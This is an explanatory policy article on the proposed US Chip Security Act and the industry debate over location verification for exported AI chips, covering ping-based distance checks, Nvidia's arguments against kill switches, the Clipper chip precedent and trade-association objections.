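# Chipmaker and industry lobbying over mandatory location verification for AI chips

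## What the proposed law would require of chipmakers

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the United States Congress, would require sellers of advanced AI chips to show that the chips they ship abroad have not ended up in China or another barred country. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies use in data centres to train and run AI systems. Nvidia is the leading designer, and AMD is its main American rival. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China and several other countries since 2022, as Tavenner explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

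The same chips can legally be exported to much of the rest of the world, though, and a server that reaches a permitted country can then be shipped elsewhere. Moving a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow is called diversion. By one estimate, smuggling, which is deliberate diversion, brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), committee chairman Brian Mast said exporters need confidence that their chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, Bloomberg Government reported in *Chip Security Bill Advances in House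 After Super Micro Case* (2026).

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the original text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), on 15 May 2025 with seven cosponsors from both parties. The newest published wording is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga drafted on 28 June 2026 to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress reliably passes. Submitting an amendment does not put it into the defence bill, and the final wording may differ. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, but that negotiators had yet to release their text.

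### Which chips, whose duty, and by when

Huizenga's June draft covers chips and computers built for data centres. It identifies them by Export Control Classification Number, the code under which the Commerce Department lists a controlled item. Code 3A090 covers the chips, and 4A090 covers the computers that contain them. A family of codes ending in ".z" covers products of similar power that Commerce lists elsewhere because of another feature, such as encryption. The draft also covers anything "functionally equivalent". It does not cover gaming cards, central processing units, the switch chips that route network traffic, or any chip that stays in the United States.

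The proposed law would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require a "chip security mechanism" for each covered product that is exported, moved between foreign countries, or transferred to a new user within a foreign country. It does not fully settle which companies would have to comply. Commerce would have to take public comment on the categories of persons the rule should bind, which could include server makers, distributors and cloud companies. Chip designers are the obvious candidates to implement any check that runs on the chip, since they control its firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Contract manufacturers such as TSMC, which fabricate chips that other companies design, would be exempt.

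The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether a product has gone illegally to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that the Commerce Department names. This is narrower than the word "tracking" implies, since the standard does not require the mechanism to determine a product's street address.

| Time after enactment | Step for the Commerce Department |
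|---|---|
| Same day | Begin assessing possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations and take comments |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and impose the requirement |
| 2 years, then yearly for three more | Assess and report on stronger mechanisms |
| Up to 2 years after such an assessment | Require the stronger mechanisms, if it chooses |

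If the President signed the bill in December 2026, the basic requirement could take effect as late as December 2027. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, thinks that is far too slow, and calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after passage. Rehman is a campaigner who claims no legal experience, but the calculation follows from the bill's deadlines. Commerce could act before those deadlines.

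In the one-year rule, Commerce may require only techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law, so it cannot order the industry to invent new ones. The requirement also applies only to the extent that it agrees with the department's own 210-day report, so if the department found few workable methods, it would need only issue a weak rule. The March committee text had set a stricter standard, "to the maximum extent practicable".

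Under Huizenga's amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives, the final rule may also require reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. A company would report when its check cannot show that a chip has stayed out of the barred countries, once it has had a reasonable time to investigate or to repair the mechanism. It would also report evidence of tampering, including an attempt to disable or fool the check. This threshold is lower than in Huizenga's earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), which asked licence holders to report only on "credible information" that a chip had moved or that someone had interfered with it. Under the newer wording, a company could have to report a chip just because it stopped responding. The passage that Rehman quotes shows that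 the March text made this reporting compulsory, while the June text lets Commerce decide whether to require it.

Commerce could also verify the ownership and location of an exported chip itself, keep a register of where each chip is and who uses it, and demand the information for that register from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or shipping the product. Breaking the rules would violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and carry that law's penalties. Commerce could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness. It would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and the figures behind the decision.

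### The ways of complying

Huizenga's definition of a chip security mechanism includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, so the mechanism does not have to be on the chip.

The least technical option is a periodic audit or inventory, in which someone counts the chips at the site where the customer has permission to keep them. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, and that a warned site can move incriminating objects before the auditors arrive. A site with missing chips would more likely use the warning to borrow or fake the servers it had resold.

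A company can instead submit what the bill calls an attestation, a regular statement that every chip it holds is accounted for. The statement must come from a company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable. American companies have to show continuous and secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. This route would suit a large American cloud provider that runs its own data centres abroad, but it would do little for a chipmaker that sells servers outright and then no longer knows where they are.

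The bill uses "attestation" in the legal sense, for a statement that relies on trust in a company. "Company attestation" is a clearer name for this, because engineers use "attestation" to mean a statement that a chip signs cryptographically, with a secret key inside the hardware, to prove its identity and what software it runs.

The remaining named option is ping-based location verification, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes as the toughest. Commerce could also accept any other mechanism or combination of mechanisms that shows "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

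The Commerce Department would choose among these options, and may set different requirements for different regions and companies according to the risk of diversion. For example, it could accept a company attestation from an American cloud provider in Ireland but require pings from a little-known reseller in South-East Asia. The bill therefore does not by itself require location software on every exported chip, and it does not guarantee any company the cheapest option.

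### How a ping limits a chip's distance

Ping-based verification relies on a landmark server, which is a trusted computer whose position the verifier knows, and on a private key that only the chip holds. It does not require a satellite receiver.

1. The server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has never used before, and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the result back.
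3. The server tests the signature against the matching public key. A valid one shows that the reply came from that particular chip. Because the number is new, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance.
4. The server reads off the time that has passed and converts it into a maximum distance.

The conversion takes one line. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. The message has to go out and come back, so only half of the elapsed time counts towards the distance:

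maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal can have covered at most 2,000 km in all, which puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably a good deal closer. Cables seldom run straight, routers hold messages up, and the chip needs a moment to sign. If signing and routing took 3 of the 10 milliseconds, only 7 remain for travel and the true limit is 700 km of cable. The server cannot know that split, so it assumes the worst case and keeps to 1,000 km. (A signal sent by radio would travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond. Someone with a private radio link could stretch the limit to about 1,500 km, and no further.)

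Whether a circle of that size is small enough depends on where the server is. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the closest part of Hainan, China's southernmost province, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so the same reply to a server there would prove very little. The verifier would need a faster reply, or replies to several servers, whose circles must all contain the chip.

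The method can show that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far away. A smuggler can add delay by holding a reply back or sending it by a longer route, but cannot remove the delay caused by distance. A chip in Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so its reply over fibre cannot reach a server there in under 26 milliseconds. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, provided that nobody has extracted its key and set up another device to answer in its place. A slow reply could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. If a chip is switched off or disconnected, it sends no reply, and the verifier cannot tell where it is.

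A ping can thus show that a chip is where it is allowed to be, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is elsewhere. This helps explain why the drafters tied reports to a failure to confirm a chip's location. Some of those failures would come from honest customers with poor connections. The time the bill allows for a company to check again matters to these customers because the server can send many pings and keep the fastest reply, and one quick reply outweighs any number of slow ones.

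### What the bill leaves out

Location verification, in the broad sense, is any method of checking where a chip is, or that it is still where it is allowed to be. Both in-person audits and checks using landmark servers count. Verification provides information without disabling the chip.

A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. Geofencing would make a chip stop working, or work less well, outside a permitted area. A backdoor is a hidden or built-in way into a product that bypasses its normal security, and an intruder could use one to steal data or shut a machine down. A ping requires none of these. Much of the industry's opposition depends on a separate question, whether the software that answers pings would give attackers a way in.

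Huizenga's amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives addresses the worry by listing what the law does not direct Commerce to do. Commerce need not require any mechanism that may hinder what a chip can do, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or one that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. It also need not require location verification that involves physical changes to hardware, so the ping method would have to run on software or firmware. Read literally, this is weaker than a ban, because it frees Commerce from having to order kill switches but does not plainly forbid them. Another item on the list preserves the enforcement powers that Commerce already holds under other laws. Supporters can fairly answer that the bill does not require a kill switch, but this clause does not guarantee foreign customers that there will never be one.

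### Who stands where

Huizenga leads the bill with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and the Republican Tom Cotton leads the companion bill in the Senate. Other supporters include Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, some companies that sell chip-tracking products, and FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours tough policy towards China. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main US chip trade body, opposes the bill and in March 2026 called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America). Nvidia, an SIA member, has also opposed a mandate. But on 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in Congress, the company announced stricter measures of its own (Dille, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, 2026). According to Faisal, one of these measures requires neoclouds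 outside the United States (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) to adopt Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software, which can track processors for US government audits.

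## Nvidia's case against backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia made its fullest public argument about controls built into chips in August 2025, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post in English and Chinese by David Reber, its chief security officer. Chinese officials had summoned the company a week earlier over American plans to track chips. On the day of the post, a senior US official spoke of possible "software or physical changes" to chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

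Reber argues that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He says "some pundits and policymakers" want controls that can disable a GPU remotely without its user's knowledge or consent. He does not name them, but such proposals existed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a critique of the bill, cites a January 2024 report from the research institute RAND. One of RAND's ideas was a chip that could do only a limited amount of processing before its user had to renew a licence.

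Reber never mentions location verification or the Chip Security Act, but several news outlets took him to be attacking both. Reuters, for example, ran the headline *Nvidia reiterates its chips have no backdoors, urges US against location verification*, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* describes the post as an appeal to abandon "hardware-level tracking or disabling features". In contrast, Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) notes that the bill would require location checks but no kill switches.

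### Reber's premises

Reber first argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. This undermines "defence in depth", security engineers' practice of layering several safeguards so that one flaw does not expose the whole system. If a manufacturer held one secret key that could shut down any of a million chips, a thief who copied it would only have to get a message through to the chips, rather than defeat each data centre's separate defences.

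The harm would depend on where the chips are used. Reber lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars, casino machines and game consoles, among others. Much of that list is barely relevant to the newest draft of the bill, which covers only products designed or marketed for data centres. It was more relevant in August 2025, when the proposal covered some high-end consumer cards, according to Tom's Hardware. Reber also lists supercomputers and AI infrastructure, which the current draft does cover.

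Reber next argues that hostile actors will find and use any built-in control, so there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor. A chip can check only whether a command has the right form and the right key, not why it was sent, so anyone who can supply both has the same power as the intended user. His main evidence for this prediction about attackers is the Clipper chip, an American encryption scheme of the 1990s.

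Reber's third premise is that the law rightly requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, "not create them". He cites no statute. His example is Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that could let a program read data it should not see. Governments and companies worked together to remove them. Reber adds that until recently this policy was "universally held and beyond question". That claim is hard to reconcile with his own account of the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted for several years.

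Some people defend a GPU kill switch by comparing it to a smartphone's "find my phone" and "remote wipe" functions. Reber replies that optional software under the user's control is not a hardware backdoor, and he compares a kill switch instead to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He adds that Nvidia has always supported diagnostic and performance-monitoring tools that run with the user's knowledge and consent. This exception for optional software could cover location software that the customer chooses to run.

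### How the Clipper chip worked

Matt Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) gives a first-hand account of the scheme. Blaze found the scheme's best-known flaw while he was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories.

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls. The government feared that criminals would use it to escape wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative and persuaded AT&T to adopt it. The government made the alternative, Clipper, public in April 1993. It encrypted calls with a strong cipher but gave the government a way to recover the key, an arrangement called key escrow:

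1. The two telephones agree on a session key, a secret that encrypts one conversation.
2. The sending chip encrypts a copy of the session key with its own unit key. The government holds a copy of every unit key, split between two agencies so that neither can use it alone.
3. The chip packs the encrypted session key (80 bits), its serial number (32 bits) and a checksum (16 bits) into a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It then encrypts the block with a key that all the chips share.
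4. The receiving chip refuses to decrypt the call until it has received a block that passes its checks.
5. An investigator who has tapped the call opens the block with the shared key and reads the serial number. The two agencies supply their halves of the unit key, which unlocks the session key and then the conversation.

The weak point was step 4. The receiving chip did not have the other chip's unit key, so it could not check whether the block held the session key. It could test only the checksum, a short number computed from the rest of the data. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one random block in 65,536 passes. Blaze used an encryption card the NSA had supplied to show that a user could try random blocks until one passed, then send it. The other telephone would accept the call and the cipher would still protect it, but an investigator who opened the block would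 find nothing of use.

The flaw therefore hurt the government but did not let outsiders listen to anyone's calls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrongly states that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". Reber's claim that researchers found flaws that could let malicious parties "tamper with the software" is also imprecise, because Blaze needed only the chip's standard interface. The Clipper design did have other weaknesses, and Frankel and Yung report their own attacks on it in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*.

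Reber has better support for the claim that Clipper created a central target. The growing database of unit keys would have been very attractive to eavesdroppers, and Blaze lists this first among the reasons the plan could not have worked, though he does not report that anyone ever stole the keys. Another reason was cost, since software could by then encrypt messages for almost nothing, while Clipper needed a special chip. AT&T, the only company that ever made a full product with Clipper, sold its telephone device for more than $1,000. Blaze thinks the published flaw may have hastened the end, but key escrow would probably have failed without it. By the end of the decade, the government had given up and relaxed its export rules for strong encryption.

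### How far a location check resembles Clipper

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page for the bill, gives three reasons to reject the comparison with Clipper. A software update could add ping-based verification, without the new hardware that Clipper required. A ping reveals nothing about the data or computations on a chip, whereas Clipper existed to read private communications. Companies would also run the location checks themselves under a public law, unlike Clipper, which was a classified programme with a secret cipher.

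The point about content is the strongest. Someone who broke into the escrow database could have read the calls of every Clipper user. A location check needs no such database, because the only keys on its server are public ones, which can't be used to impersonate a chip. The worst a thief could take from the server is a list of who has which chips and roughly where they are. That list could still be sensitive. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries that attackers could learn the location of chips in military and critical infrastructure systems, although the newest draft does not apply to chips inside the United States.

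The claim about company control has become less accurate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says companies would notify the government only after finding credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That fits the earlier drafts, but under the June 2026 amendment, a chip's failure to respond could be enough to trigger a report, and Commerce could keep its own register of chips.

The Chip Security Act would go further than Clipper did by making some form of verification a legal duty. In its reply to Blaze, the US standards agency, NIST (1994), stressed that key escrow was available to the private sector "on a strictly voluntary basis". The government pushed companies towards it through export rules, which let products with Clipper be sold abroad freely but required a special licence for other strong encryption. The Act would also use export law. Commerce might accept an audit or a company's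 attestation instead of a ping, but an exporter could not refuse every form of verification.

Clipper most clearly shows how hard it is to make a device enforce a rule against its own user. A smuggler wants to fool a location check just as a criminal wanted to avoid a wiretap. Guessing would not work today, because a modern digital signature is far too long to find by trial and error. The smuggler would have to extract the private key, tamper with the software or set up another device to answer. The flaw Blaze found is therefore a better reason to doubt that a mandate would catch smugglers than to think it would endanger honest customers.

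### Whether a ping opens a way in

A ping would not be a backdoor in Reuters' sense of the word, which means something hidden, because the law would require it openly and the customer would know about it. Answering a ping also does not give the server permission to read files, run programs or change settings. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* likewise concludes that neither pinging nor the bill needs a kill switch or a backdoor.

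The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a chip with location software would keep computing even if someone moved it to China, because the software could not slow it down or turn it off. The software could use cryptographic remote attestation, which Nvidia's chips already support. Nvidia also promotes much more revealing tools to its customers, including ones that record each chip's power use and temperature. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia's own statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

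That quotation omits the word "optional" from Reber's phrase "optional software features", and a mandate would make the software compulsory. The page also overstates the bill's protections when it says the text "explicitly forbids" kill switches. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) overstates them too, describing the March version as having a clause that "ensures" required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. The clause in the June text is weaker than a ban.

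Nvidia's best rejoinder is that any function that communicates with the outside world adds to a system's attack surface, meaning the points where an intruder could try to get in or take data out. This argument holds even if a ping is not a backdoor. Location software has to receive a message, check that it came from the right server, request a signature from the chip and send back an answer. A programming error in any of these steps could give an intruder access to the machine, even though the software was meant only to report a distance. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes this case and adds that older chips could keep their flaws long after newer ones have better software.

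A mandate would make such errors harder to deal with. A data-centre operator who learns of a serious flaw in an optional tool can uninstall it immediately. If the law required the tool, uninstalling it would stop the chip from answering pings, and the operator might have to explain to Commerce why it had stopped. A widely used tool would also be a more valuable target, because attackers could use one flaw against many companies at once.

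The extra risk depends on what the customer already runs. A timed check adds little risk for a cloud company that uses remote attestation every day, but a laboratory that keeps its machines off the internet for security would have to open a connection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that such sites could use on-site audits or company attestations. That is a good answer if Commerce accepts those options for the site in question, which the bill leaves to the department. The group also points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips, but a prototype that measures distance correctly could still have security flaws.

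The attack-surface objection is correct but modest. It applies to every remote management tool Nvidia offers, and engineers usually respond by keeping the software small, letting outsiders inspect it and fixing errors quickly. Nvidia will also find the objection harder to make now that it requires foreign neoclouds to use its own location software.

### What the bill could lead to

The other half of the reply concerns later requirements. The 2025 Senate bill directed the Commerce and Defense departments to examine "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which quotes the passage, concludes that American manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch. The bill called only for a study of these methods, but the worry was reasonable, since one obvious way to modify the functionality of such a chip is to disable it.

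That phrase is absent from the June 2026 House amendment. The amendment would still require Commerce to assess possible improvements, including ways to prevent tampering and any other method the Secretary thinks appropriate for "the prevention of unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. A remote shutdown could count as preventing unauthorized use. Commerce could then require any improvement it judged appropriate without another vote in Congress.

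The kill-switch clause may not prevent this, because it provides only that the law does not "direct" Commerce to require such a switch. The Secretary *may* use the power over improvements, so on a literal reading Commerce could choose to require a kill switch without being directed to. A court might disagree, given that Congress named kill switches as something it was not asking for. Congress could remove most of the doubt by changing "direct" to "permit". The amendment also offers some protection against careless design, as Commerce would have to analyse whether each method could introduce new vulnerabilities or reduce performance, and prioritise limiting risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

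Bill Foster, the bill's leading Democrat in the House, wants to go further. In a November 2026 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, he announced plans for a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. Neither account explains what the chip would connect to, who would issue the licences or how long they would last.

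The idea predates the Chip Security Act. Ten days before the Act was introduced, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that Foster wanted to track chips and to stop them from booting up without a proper licence under the export controls. He accepted that the second goal would be technically harder but thought it was time to start discussing both.

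An operating licence would be a kill switch in practice, because the issuer could disable a chip without a shutdown command by refusing to renew its licence. Reber's first two premises would apply in full. An attacker who took over the licensing system could withhold approval from thousands of law-abiding customers, and anyone who stole the key that signs the licences could issue them to smugglers. Even an ordinary fault in the system could stop chips from starting, unless the designers allowed a grace period.

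The fear that location checks are the first step towards remote control is more than speculation, because Foster, a leading sponsor, has wanted both since before the bill existed. His plan doesn't prove that one will lead to the other. But the identity key that lets a chip answer a ping could also help a licensing system recognise that chip, so a location law would make a later licensing law easier to carry out. Foreign customers who read the interview have some reason to ask what they would be agreeing to in the long run.

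But this is one member's plan for a separate law, which would need its own majority in both chambers and the President's signature. Foster's plan to introduce a new bill also suggests that he does not think the present one would create operating licences. The drafters have moved in the opposite direction, from studying how to modify illegally acquired chips to stating that they do not require kill switches or geofencing. The more immediate risk for Nvidia is Commerce's loosely limited power over improvements, which it could use without further legislation.

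### Which premises apply to location checks

Reber's premise about single points of failure applies only to remote disabling. If every landmark server went offline, companies would have trouble reporting their chips' locations, but the chips would keep running. The premise that the law should not make companies create vulnerabilities also fits a kill switch much better than location software. A kill switch that works as designed is dangerous because it lets an outsider stop the machine, while location software is dangerous only if it has a bug, which the company should fix under Reber's own principle.

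The prediction that attackers will look for ways in applies to both kill switches and location pings. But a ping's intended function would give attackers little beyond a rough location, so they would have to find a flaw in it to do more. Of the premises, the distinction between optional and compulsory software counts most directly against a location mandate. That distinction concerns the owner's consent, so it applies even if the software is perfectly secure.

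Nvidia appears never to have published a security argument against location verification alone. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the company had claimed it cannot track its products after selling them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as describing software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop". According to Bot Mutiny, when *MIT Technology Review* asked in October 2026 whether Nvidia's own software could prevent smuggling, the company replied that diversion was "insignificant". That reply disputes the need for a check but does not address whether one would be safe. The public case against the location requirement itself has come mainly from trade associations and policy groups.

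## The positions of the trade associations, AMD and server makers

Seven trade associations publicly argued against the location requirement in a detailed letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 21 July 2025, about two weeks before Reber's post. They were SIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), the wireless association CTIA, the Cybersecurity Coalition, the technology executives' group TechNet, and the Technology Trade Regulation Alliance (TTRA). No chipmaker or server maker signed in its own name. The associations said they strongly opposed diversion and asked the committee to consider alternatives before it voted on the bill.

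The original bill would have taken effect 180 days after enactment, according to Transformer. Some critics called this unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. The June 2026 draft allows a year and does not call for location checks that need new hardware.

### The objections in the July 2025 letter

The associations mainly complained that nobody had tested location checks at global scale, against people trying to defeat them, or for reliability and security. They gave little weight to demonstrations in closed, controlled settings. They have a good point about adversaries, because customers who volunteer for a trial, unlike smugglers, have no reason to cheat. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that Nvidia now makes foreign neoclouds prove where their GPUs are, which weakens the point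 about scale.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls the demand for global validation a Catch-22, because companies have little reason to install a check everywhere until a law requires it, but the associations did not want the law until somebody had shown that the check worked everywhere. Nvidia's decision partly resolves this problem, though it came 16 months after the letter.

The associations also objected that the bill presumed reliable internet connections. Some data centres have little or no connection, often by design, and a chip in an "air-gapped" site, which has no outside link, can't answer a ping. This was a fair criticism of the original text, but the drafters were already changing it. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text dated 15 July 2025, six days before the letter, would have let companies comply through periodic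 audits or inventories at the customer's site. The associations may not have seen this draft.

TechNet repeats the objection in its own article and says that continuous checks assume "persistent network access". None of the options in the June 2026 draft needs a permanent connection. A site that goes online once a month could answer its pings then, and a completely isolated one could admit auditors, if Commerce allowed it. The remaining problem is mainly the expense of sending people to remote sites.

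The associations also doubted that anyone could track tens of millions of chips and servers, including those already in use around the world. The number to be tracked depends heavily on what the law covers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* points out that the draft excludes consumer hardware, and with it a very large number of graphics cards. The requirement also would not cover data-centre chips already abroad unless they were moved or changed owner. Old chips would become subject to it gradually as owners resold them, and some might be awkward to check by software.

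The associations' objection to paperwork is stronger now than it was in 2025. They called the duty to notify the government burdensome when it still depended on "credible information". The June 2026 draft lowers that threshold, so a careful company with thousands of servers in places with poor connections might file many reports about machines that had not moved.

The reports might also be hard to interpret. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose website also carries submissions by the Cybersecurity Coalition, gives the example of a chip in Singapore. It could belong to a regional cloud run by Google or Microsoft, or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model, and its location would be the same in both cases.

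### Remote rental

The associations themselves raised a gap in location verification. A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, by renting time on one in another country over the internet or by sending staff abroad with its data. A ping would not reveal either practice, because the chip would still be in its permitted location. The associations cited press reports of both, including one about Chinese engineers who had flown out with suitcases full of hard drives.

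The Commerce Department has since dealt with rental separately. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An overseas data centre now needs a US licence if it supplies companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. Those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. If these are the "total processing performance" points that US export rules already use, the limit equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, at about 15,800 points each.

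Some sellers have gone further than the rule requires, telling neoclouds they will not supply GPUs if any of the capacity goes to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report summarised in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

The associations were right that location checks cannot stop remote use, but this was never a strong reason to reject the checks. Commerce can use them against smuggling and regulate rental separately by asking who the customers are. The new rule may even make location checks more useful, because if Chinese companies find it harder to rent chips abroad, some will probably be willing to pay more for smuggled ones.

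### A NIST review before any statute

The associations wanted Congress to start by giving more money to the agencies that enforce export controls. They cited June 2025 testimony by the head of BIS, and said the agencies needed better intelligence tools to identify dishonest buyers. They argued that technical requirements in law should be a last resort.

They also wanted NIST, the standards agency that, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department, to review location checks with companies, academics and other parts of government. NIST would decide whether each proposed mechanism, in hardware, firmware or software, was technically sound and practical to deploy, and would develop standards for those that were.

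The associations went into little more detail and left the difficult choices open. NIST would presumably have to settle how often a check may wrongly fail an honest customer and how well a chip must protect its private key. It would need a way to test a mechanism against someone who owns the machine and has months to attack it. It might also have to decide whether chips from Nvidia and AMD should answer the same landmark servers. The associations did not say what result would satisfy them, or whether they would accept a method that works well in most data centres but is useless in a few.

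Under the heading "Standards Before Statutes", TechNet says it wants the reviewers to also consider international law and data sovereignty, meaning a country's control over data held inside its borders. Engineers who can measure how often a ping fails are not well placed to judge whether the Malaysian government would regard one as an intrusion.

The associations proposed no deadline for the review, so it is unclear how long it would take. NIST's past projects have varied widely in length. It produced its first cybersecurity framework in a year, from February 2013 to February 2014, because a presidential order set that limit. Its first standards for quantum-resistant encryption, a much broader subject than location checks, took almost eight years, from a call for proposals in December 2016 to publication in August 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the proposed review would take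 years, but the associations did not ask for a review of that length. If Congress had ordered a one-year review when the letter arrived, NIST would have finished in July 2026, and Congress has still not passed the bill.

The current bill also includes a review, and Commerce would have to report on it to Congress within 210 days. The two plans differ most in what happens if the reviewers are slow or cannot agree. The bill would still require Commerce to issue some rule within a year, while under the associations' plan exporters would have no new duty unless Congress later passed a law imposing one.

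That default would protect companies from a bad mandate if the checks proved unreliable, but it would mainly help smugglers if the checks worked. The smuggling estimate Tavenner cites comes to more than 450,000 chips in two years, so an extra year could matter a good deal, although nobody knows how many of those chips a location check would have caught.

### SIA's statement of March 2026

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) issued a statement on its own in early March 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee was about to take up the Chip Security Act. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), SIA president John Neuffer says the association "cannot support blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms of this kind.

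Neuffer's statement is more strongly worded than the 2025 letter. Both call the technology untested, but the letter from SIA and the other associations treated feasibility as an open question for NIST to answer, while Neuffer calls the mechanisms "potentially infeasible". He doesn't mention NIST or more money for enforcement, and offers only to "explore approaches" with Congress. He also omits the practical problems the letter raised, including air-gapped sites and remote rental. He puts more weight on foreign customers' trust and on exports of the "American AI technology stack", a phrase from an executive order that President Trump signed two days after the 2025 letter. Some of these omissions may mean little, since the statement is two paragraphs long and the letter is two pages.

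The word "on-chip" is a more serious problem. The July 2025 draft already allowed audits, and so does the text that the committee approved later that month, as Rehman points out. An audit can consist of an inspector counting servers, which requires no on-chip mechanism. SIA may have been responding to the bill as Huizenga introduced it, because the committee had not yet adopted the new wording, but its description no longer fits the proposal.

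SIA's doubts about feasibility are also hard to reconcile with what its largest member reportedly told Congress. According to Newsroom America, Foster says Nvidia's representatives reacted to the proposed measures in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked it to confirm this. SIA speaks for many companies, though, and something that is easy for Nvidia could be difficult for another member. Neuffer doesn't say which members or products he has in mind.

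### What ITI concedes

Another article from March 2026, DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, carries the byline of the magazine's bureau, but the signature at the end shows that Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) wrote it. ITI's members make hardware and software and run data centres and cloud services. ITI did not sign the 2025 letter.

Flynn begins by conceding that there are "valid commercial reasons for companies to pursue location verification", which SIA has not conceded. He objects to the government's role, which he thinks would make foreign customers suspect that Washington controls American AI products, but he does not call the technology untested or infeasible. He calls the existing worries of allied countries "unfounded", so his case depends on what customers might believe rather than on what a location check would do.

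This argument is narrower than SIA's and in one way stronger, because successful tests would not refute it. But it involves a large concession. If companies have good business reasons to know where their chips are, the software is worth building anyway, and much of its cost would arise even without a law. Nvidia's new rule for neoclouds is consistent with Flynn's position because a company imposed it, not the government, though customers may not care about that difference.

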